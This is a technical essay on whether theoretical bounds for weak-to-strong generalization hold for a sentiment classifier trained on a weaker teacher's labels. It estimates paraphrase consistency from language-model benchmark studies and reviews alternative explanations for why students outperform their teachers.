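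Average accuracy usually moved by no more than five points, but in the worst combination of model and benchmark, 47% of the questions received conflicting answers across their wordings. For each of these questions, at least one paraphrase has a different answer from the original, so the original is non-robust at η = 0. The share of questions with conflicting answers is therefore a lower bound on ρ. For GPT-3.5, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, this share was 40% on SimpleQA and 31% on TruthfulQA.

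Some of these would count as non-robust even with a positive tolerance. Faghih and colleagues also report how often the answer to the original wording differs from the most common answer across all the wordings. When it does, more than half of the paraphrases must have a different answer from the original, since otherwise the original's answer would be the most common. Such a question is non-robust at any tolerance up to one half, and it adds at least half its own share to γ.

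For GPT-3.5, the original answer differed from the most common one on 21.8% of SimpleQA questions, 16.5% of TruthfulQA questions and 12.7% of GSM8K questions. Its average inconsistency was therefore at least half of each rate, or 10.9%, 8.2% and 6.4%. The highest rate for any model was about 23%, which means γ was at least 11%.

The accuracy figures give a weaker lower bound on γ that covers every model. If a model is more accurate on the original questions than on the average wording, it must have changed its answers on a share of pairs at least as large as the accuracy gap. On GSM8K the gap was between 3.3 and 6.4 points for each of the 13 models, and 4.3 points for GPT-4.1, so by this measure γ was at least 3.3% for all of them. Since no input can contribute more than its own share to γ, the strict ρ was also at least 3.3%.

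Imperfect paraphrases may account for part of this. Human annotators agreed that a paraphrase asked the same thing as the original in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The remaining 2% to 8% is about as large as the accuracy gaps on GSM8K. Faulty paraphrases can also inflate the share of questions with conflicting answers, because one faulty paraphrase is enough to create a conflict. If 4% of paraphrases were faulty, a third of questions with ten paraphrases would have at least one. A faulty paraphrase matters only if it changes the graded answer, and Faghih and colleagues found that a stricter check with several judges left their conclusions unchanged. The comparison with the most common answer is the most reliable of the three measures, since a few faulty paraphrases can rarely change more than half of the answers to a question.

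Two other studies measure consistency question by question. *RoParQ* (2025) proposes a score called XParaCon for multiple-choice questions. The score is the standard deviation of accuracy across each question's paraphrases, averaged over all questions and converted to a negative base-2 logarithm. If each answer is either right or wrong, a score of X implies that γ is at least 2 × 4⁻ˣ. For example, a model with a score of 3 has a γ of at least 3.1%. A model would need a score of at least 4.9 to meet the generous limit of 0.23% for the film reviews.

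*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports the whole distribution of answer changes over questions, which is the form of data ρ requires. Even the most consistent models in its tests changed their answers on some questions. High consistency often went with low accuracy. Such consistency wouldn't help a student, because a student that is wrong on many good inputs disagrees with the teacher on those inputs. For the negative film reviews, each extra point of disagreement lowers the break-even fraction by about five points.

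### Students trained on a weaker model's labels

None of the models in these tests learned from a weaker teacher's labels. There seems to be no published value of ρ or γ for a weak-to-strong student, although one may exist in such a large literature.

*Generalizing Trust*, by Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), is the closest work. They fine-tuned small Pythia language models as teachers and larger ones as students, and tested robustness on AdvGLUE++, a benchmark of sentences altered to mislead a classifier. When neither model had any robustness training, little robustness carried over to the student. Significantly more carried over when both models also trained on altered examples. This suggests that an ordinary weak-to-strong student doesn't become robust just by being larger than its teacher. Calculating ρ from such results would require the student's answers to both versions of each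 sentence. The difference between its accuracies on the two versions would give at least a lower limit.

Researchers have also tested weak-to-strong students on data that differ from the training data. *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2026) studies data with a minority group, such as pictures of cows in a desert when most cows appear in pastures. In its theory, the student always improves on the teacher if it has enough pseudolabels and the minority group is equally common in both models' training data. If the group's share differs, the student may fail to improve however many pseudolabels it has.

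A difference in accuracy between two groups becomes inconsistency if the analyst treats a change of background as an allowed variation. For example, a student that is right on 95% of cows in pastures and 80% of the same cows in deserts must change its answer on at least 15% of the pairs. These pairs count towards ρ only if the bound needs the links between their two images for its expansion assumption.

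Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that students with ordinary weak-to-strong training often did worse than their teachers when the data shifted. Theorem B.1 implies that if a student is less accurate than its teacher on a class the theorem covers, then either ρ is above the break-even fraction or the student fails the entry condition. With low enough expansion or high enough disagreement, the break-even fraction may be zero or negative, so lower accuracy alone doesn't show that the student was inconsistent. It does show that good average results on familiar data can't replace a measurement of ρ.

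### Which guarantees are left?

The self-training results are very unlikely to apply to the film-review student. On the negative reviews, Theorem C.2 and Lemma 4.2 allow at most about 3% of inputs to be non-robust, and the bound of Cai and colleagues allows even less over the whole task. The image classifiers were non-robust on ten times the 3% limit. All 13 language models also exceeded 3% on GSM8K, but some did so only narrowly, and faulty paraphrases leave some doubt about those. Theorem 4.3 doesn't apply however consistent the student is, because Lang and colleagues didn't train it with the special loss the theorem requires.

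The simplified weak-to-strong bound, Theorem 4.1, allows the student to be non-robust on up to 7% of inputs. GPT-3.5 was well above that on both factual benchmarks, even counting only the questions where its answers to most paraphrases differed from its answer to the original.

The guarantees based on average inconsistency fail by a wide margin. For the film reviews, γ would have to be below 0.23% on the most generous assumptions, but the language models had a γ of at least 3.3% on GSM8K, and GPT-3.5 had up to 10.9%. Models newer than these, which date from 2025 or earlier, may be more consistent, but their γ would have to be less than a tenth as large.

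Theorem B.1 is the only bound for which the answer is unclear. Its break-even fraction of 26%, or up to 38% with full overlap, is close to the measured minimum values of 31% to 34% for the image classifiers and 31% to 40% for GPT-3.5. The film-review student may be more consistent than GPT-3.5 was on factual questions, because judging whether a long review is positive is easier than recalling an obscure fact, and because SentenceBERT's training gives related texts similar embeddings. Rewording a review may therefore move its embedding only slightly relative to the student's decision boundary.

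The strict definition of robustness covers every paraphrase the model could produce, but the tests on language models used only a limited number. If the student changed its answer on one paraphrase of a review in a thousand, the review would count as non-robust, yet a sample of ten paraphrases would reveal this only about 1% of the time. If the definition allowed changed answers on up to 0.1% of paraphrases, the review would count as robust. The theorem might still apply at that tolerance, provided that more than 0.1% of the paraphrases of good reviews fall in the bad set. Lang and colleagues measured neither that share nor the student's consistency, so we can't yet use the theorem to determine whether the improvement on negative reviews was guaranteed.

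## What can be done when the guarantee is vacuous, and what else could explain the improvement?

If a student's non-robust fraction ρ is above the break-even fraction, an engineer can narrow the neighbourhoods, train the student to be more consistent, or split each class into regions and bound them separately. Each change makes some other term in the bound worse or harder to measure. If none restores the guarantee, the student may still be better than its teacher, possibly for reasons unrelated to neighbours.

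### Narrower neighbourhoods

The theorems of Lang and colleagues hold for any symmetric definition of neighbours, so an analyst can count fewer inputs as neighbours. This lowers ρ, but it also lowers the expansion factor c or requires a larger minimum set size q.

The ten film reviews from earlier show the effect. Take the student that copied the rule on B1 and was right on the other nine reviews, so α = 0.3 and e = 0.2. B1 is linked to G1, G2 and G3, B2 to G4, G5 and G6, and B3 to G7. Suppose a narrower definition drops the links G3–B1, G6–B2 and G7–B3, one from each bad review.

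| Links | ρ | c | q | Ceiling from Theorem B.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 40% | 0.78 | 0 | 0.40 |
| One dropped from each bad review | 30% | 0.47 | 3/7 | none |
| Only B1's three links dropped | 0% | 0.39 | 3/7 | 0.30 |

With the narrower definition, G3, G6 and G7 have no bad neighbours, so q must be at least 3/7. Theorem B.1 then covers only students for which disagreements and non-robust inputs together make up at most 27% of the class. For this student they make up 50%, so the theorem gives no bound, even though ρ has fallen.

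The last row shows the result of removing exactly the links on which the student is inconsistent. The student is now robust everywhere, but the ceiling only falls to 0.30, the teacher's error rate. Removing fewer links can also lower the ceiling. For the student that copied the rule on B3, removing the single link between G7 and B3 lowers it from 0.20 to 0.17.

In the extreme case, an analyst could count two inputs as neighbours only if the student gives them the same answer. Every student would then have ρ = 0, even one that copies its teacher. The copying student's good inputs would have no bad neighbours, so its c would be zero. To measure c for any other student, the analyst would need true labels to see which of the teacher's mistakes that student had corrected. With those labels, they could calculate the student's error directly.

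For the negative film reviews, lowering the expansion c by 0.01 from its measured value lowers the break-even fraction by about 0.7 percentage points. To help, a narrower definition of a paraphrase would therefore have to reduce the fraction of non-robust reviews by more than about 0.7 points for each 0.01 it lowers c. Lang and colleagues measured c for only one definition, so we don't know whether any narrower one would do this.

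### Training for consistency

An engineer can also lower ρ directly by adding a penalty to the training loss whenever the student answers two neighbours differently. In their conclusion, Lang and colleagues suggest a similar approach, which is to find a neighbourhood structure and a class of student models that expand well together, then choose the student that best fits the weak labels while staying as robust as possible. They don't propose a training method or test the idea.

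Consistency training can make a student worse. The student that copied the rule on B3 is right on G7 and wrong on B3, with an overall error of 0.1. Consistency training could make it right on both, reducing the error to zero, or wrong on both, doubling it to 0.2. Either way, the student then contradicts exactly one of the two pseudolabels, so e rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the pseudolabels don't favour one outcome over the other. The ceiling from Theorem B.1 stays at 0.2 because the rise in e cancels the benefit of the lower ρ.

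For the negative film reviews, consistency training would improve the guarantee only if it reduced the share of non-robust reviews by more than about five percentage points for each point of disagreement it added.

The evidence on whether such training helps accuracy is mixed. Lang and colleagues cite *Characterizing the Impacts of Semi-supervised Learning for Weak Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that adversarial training has "fairly limited value" for correcting pseudolabels. That study built a modular framework to compare semi-supervised techniques, which also learn from unlabelled inputs, when the labels come from sources such as hand-written rules. But consistency training helped Cai and colleagues' image classifiers, and training on altered examples helped Pawelczyk and colleagues' students become more robust.

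Consistency training could bring ρ below the break-even fraction without changing accuracy, so a small gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the training helps someone who wants a guarantee. Testing this would require measuring ρ and e, as well as accuracy, before and after the training.

### Bounding regions separately

Lang and colleagues state their bounds for whole classes, but the proofs work for any division of the inputs in which each part has a single true label. An analyst can therefore split each class into the inputs where the student is consistent and those where it isn't.

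Suppose 60% of the labelled negative reviews are plainly worded and 40% are ironic. In each group, the teacher is wrong on 20% of the reviews and c = 0.8. No links cross between the groups. On the plain reviews, the student has e = 0.2 and ρ = 0.08. On the ironic reviews, it copies every pseudolabel and is non-robust everywhere.

| Part of the class | e | ρ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All negative reviews together | 12% | 44.8% | 20.4% |
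| Plain reviews | 20% | 8% | 14% |
| Ironic reviews | 0% | 100% | 20%, from e + α |

The bound for the whole class is vacuous, but bounding its two groups separately guarantees an error of at most 14% on the plain reviews. The weighted average of the two bounds is 16.4%, so the student must have a lower error than the teacher over the whole class.

The improvement comes from the elementary ceiling e + α, which caps the error on the ironic reviews at 20%, however inconsistent the student is there. When the bound is calculated for the whole class, the excess inconsistency on ironic reviews cancels part of the guarantee for plain ones. If ρ on the ironic reviews were exactly 80%, where the bound in Theorem B.1 equals e + α, splitting the class would leave the overall ceiling unchanged but would still show where the student is guaranteed to improve.

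To use the split, the analyst must know α, c and e for each region. Estimating α and c requires true labels, and the film-review test set contains only about a hundred mislabelled negative reviews. Dividing them equally among four regions would double the standard error of each estimate of c, from about 0.04 to 0.08. A split also discards links between regions. If most of the ironic reviews' good neighbours were plain reviews, separating the two groups would lower c in both.

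### Overlap density as a choice of region

The theorem of Shin and colleagues applies Lang and colleagues' argument to particular regions. It uses overlap inputs, which contain both an easy and a hard pattern, to bound the student's error on inputs that contain only the hard pattern:

student error ≤ e_H + ε₂ − 2cε₂(1 − e_O − ρ_O).

Here ε₂ is the teacher's error rate on hard-only inputs, and e_H is the student's disagreement with the teacher on those inputs. The term e_O is the student's disagreement with the teacher on overlap inputs that the teacher labelled correctly, and ρ_O is the share of these overlap inputs at which the student is not robust. The expansion factor c measures how well these overlap inputs connect to the mislabelled hard-only ones.

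The theorem keeps the penalty for non-robust inputs, with a coefficient of 2cε₂, but counts only those among the correctly labelled overlap inputs. With ε₂ = e_H = 0.4, c = 0.8 and e_O = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.224 + 0.64ρ_O, so the student is guaranteed to improve on the teacher's 40% error if ρ_O is below about 28%. The formal version in the appendix uses robust expansion, which avoids the problem described earlier with the simplified statement.

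To use this, an engineer has to find the overlap inputs. Shin and colleagues first set aside the inputs on which the teacher had low confidence, as likely hard-only inputs. From the rest, they picked those whose features were most similar to the hard-only ones. They then varied the share of detected overlap inputs in the training data, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model as teacher and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as student. Across 19 datasets, the student's accuracy generally rose with the share of overlap inputs, and with too few of them it could do worse than its teacher. This supports the claim that overlap inputs matter, but it isn't evidence about the robustness condition, because the main experiments did not measure c or ρ_O.

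### Inputs that the teacher left unlabelled

A guarantee can also hold on inputs without pseudolabels, where the student only has to beat guessing. Lang and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 covers this case, assuming that unlabelled inputs expand to both the good and the bad set. If a robust student is wrong on an unlabelled input, it is also wrong on that input's good neighbours, so it disagrees with the teacher there. If it is right, it disagrees with the teacher on the bad neighbours. The total disagreement e therefore limits how often the student can be wrong.

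Let u be the share of unlabelled inputs at which the student is robust and wrong, and let ρ now be the non-robust share of the unlabelled inputs. With expansion factors c₁ to the good set and c₂ to the bad set, and q = 0, the argument gives

e ≥ (1 − α)c₁u + αc₂(1 − u − ρ).

For the positive film reviews, Lang and colleagues measured c₁ = 0.75 and c₂ = 0.55. With α = 0.33 and e = 0.29, u is at most 0.34 + 0.57ρ, and the student's error is at most 0.34 + 1.57ρ. This bound is below one half when ρ is below about 10%. For labelled positive reviews, Theorem B.1 gave no guarantee even at ρ = 0.

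The theorem's condition is stricter for the unlabelled negative reviews, whose c₁ is only 0.16. It requires e + ρ to be below c₁(1 − α), or about 0.14. Since e is 0.12, ρ must be below about 2%.

### What an engineer can check from data

All of these calculations need a value for c. Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 shows that one can, in principle, estimate c from a finite sample.

Samples of good and bad reviews will usually contain no two reviews that paraphrase each other. The theorem therefore assumes a procedure, like the one Lang and colleagues used on the film reviews, that takes a bad input and returns one of its good neighbours. This gives a lower estimate of how much of the bad set a subset of the good set reaches, since the procedure may miss other neighbours in the subset.

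The earlier limit on how far measured expansion can exceed the true value holds for all the subsets at once. For the film-review student, reducing the limit's error term to 0.1 would take about 20 million mislabelled reviews, even ignoring the theorem's logarithmic factor.

Lang and colleagues prove that the sets of inputs on which students are wrong are no more complex than the model class. But the error bounds use only the part of each set where the student is also robust. The proof doesn't cover these smaller sets, which could be more complex and so require an even larger sample.

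The analyst also has to find the subset that expands least. Checking every possible subset is coNP-complete, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. The theorem requires checking only the subsets that some student could produce, but Lang and colleagues still describe this search as intractable. They searched over five trained students, which can miss the worst subset and so overestimate c. The neighbour-finding procedure tends to underestimate c, and Theorem 5.1 does not correct for either error.

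The theorem also covers only ordinary expansion, so it gives no estimate of c at a positive neighbour tolerance η.

### Students improve without robustness training

An obvious objection is that students improve on their teachers without anyone making them robust. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained strong language models on the outputs of weaker ones. Lang and colleagues report that the students widely improved on their teachers, and cite this as evidence that correction requires neither adversarial training nor strict robustness. Later experiments by Shin and colleagues also support this. Their students were linear classifiers on Llama 3's features, and the procedure had no step to make them robust.

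Strict robustness isn't necessary for improvement. In the fully connected class from earlier, the student was non-robust at every input under the strict definition but still reduced the error from 20% to 4%.

The theorems give only sufficient conditions, so a student that improves when the bound is vacuous does not contradict them. To contradict them, a student would have to meet all the conditions, have ρ below the break-even fraction, and still do worse than its teacher. Even then, the likely explanation would be that c or ρ was measured wrongly, or that some neighbours had different true labels.

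The objection is stronger when the theorems are used to explain the improvement. If most students that improve have a vacuous bound, the bound doesn't explain why they improve. The argument about neighbours might still explain it, because that argument applies to a particular student, while the bound has to hold for the worst student with the same α, e, c and ρ. For example, the student that copied the rule on B1 has a vacuous ceiling of 0.40 but corrected B2 and B3. Each of those two points has a good neighbour where the student is right and robust, which is enough to force the correction under the strict definition.

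An analyst with true labels could therefore count how many of a student's corrections have at least one such neighbour. If few do, the argument can't account for most of the improvement. A high count would be weaker evidence in the argument's favour, because a student that is accurate for some other reason will also be right and consistent on many neighbouring inputs.

### Explanations that do not use neighbours

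Several theories derive an improvement from how the student is trained or from which functions it can represent. They replace robustness with other assumptions, some of which are just as strong.

**Misfit.** Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure error by the average squared difference between two functions. They assume that the student can represent a convex set of functions, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. In the simplest case, the true function is in the set and training finds the function in the set that is closest to the teacher. Then

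student error ≤ teacher error − misfit,

where the misfit is the squared difference between the student and the teacher.

The proof is geometric. Because the set is convex, the straight path from the student to the true function stays inside the set. No point on that path is closer to the teacher than the student is, so the angle at the student between the teacher and the true function is at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the teacher to the true function is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

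In this theory, a larger misfit means a larger guaranteed gain, whereas in the bounds based on neighbours, more disagreement raises the upper bound on the student's error. The equation from the start of this subject, student error = e + α − 2s for two labels, shows how both can be true. Disagreement helps if it consists of corrections. If every disagreement were a correction, s would equal e and the student's error would be α − e, which has the same form as the misfit result. In the worst of the film-review student's five runs, about 79% of disagreements were corrections on negative reviews but only 47% on positive ones, so in practice disagreement alone is a poor guide to the gain.

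Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the result to other losses, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For model classes that aren't convex, they considered weighted combinations of several strong models. This adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

Benign overfitting could also explain the improvement. Wu and Sahai (2025) studied a student that fits the teacher's labels on the training data, including the mistakes, and still does well on new inputs. This can happen if the inputs vary a lot in a few directions, which carry the true pattern, and only a little in a great many others. The student can fit individual wrong labels using the low-variation directions, which have little effect on its answers elsewhere. The result assumes Gaussian inputs with a particular pattern of variation, and applies in the limit of large problems. In that limit, the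 teacher can be close to random guessing, and the student either generalises successfully or does no better than guessing, depending on the parameters.

A student like this agrees with every pseudolabel in its training set. In the neighbour bounds, e is the student's disagreement with the pseudolabels over the whole population, which can be much larger. Measuring e on the training data would make the student look as if it only copies the pseudolabels.

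Early stopping could explain the improvement. Medvedev and colleagues (2025) analysed a teacher with few units and a student with many, both two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. The student can outperform the teacher if training stops early enough, because it learns some patterns much faster than others.

A simplified calculation shows why. Gradient descent with squared loss and very small steps fits a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of a pattern with learning rate λ by time t. If the true pattern has λ = 1 and the teacher's mistakes have λ = 0.01, then at t = 5 the student has learned 99% of the true pattern and only 5% of the mistakes. If training continues indefinitely, the student learns both completely and becomes a copy of the teacher. This explanation therefore works only if the mistakes lie mostly in patterns the student learns slowly and there is some way to choose when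 to stop. Many studies use true labels to make that choice, but an engineer with only a weak teacher would not have them.

Shin and colleagues also describe a theory by Somerstep and colleagues (2024), who treat the problem as transferring latent knowledge from the weak model to the strong one. In their account, ordinary training on pseudolabels often leads the strong model to repeat the weak model's errors, so they propose refining the labels before training.

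These explanations imply different results for the same student. If early stopping is responsible, the improvement should shrink as training continues, whereas under benign overfitting it should persist even after the student fits every training label. If consistency between neighbours is responsible, the corrections should be concentrated on mislabelled inputs whose good neighbours the student answers correctly and consistently.
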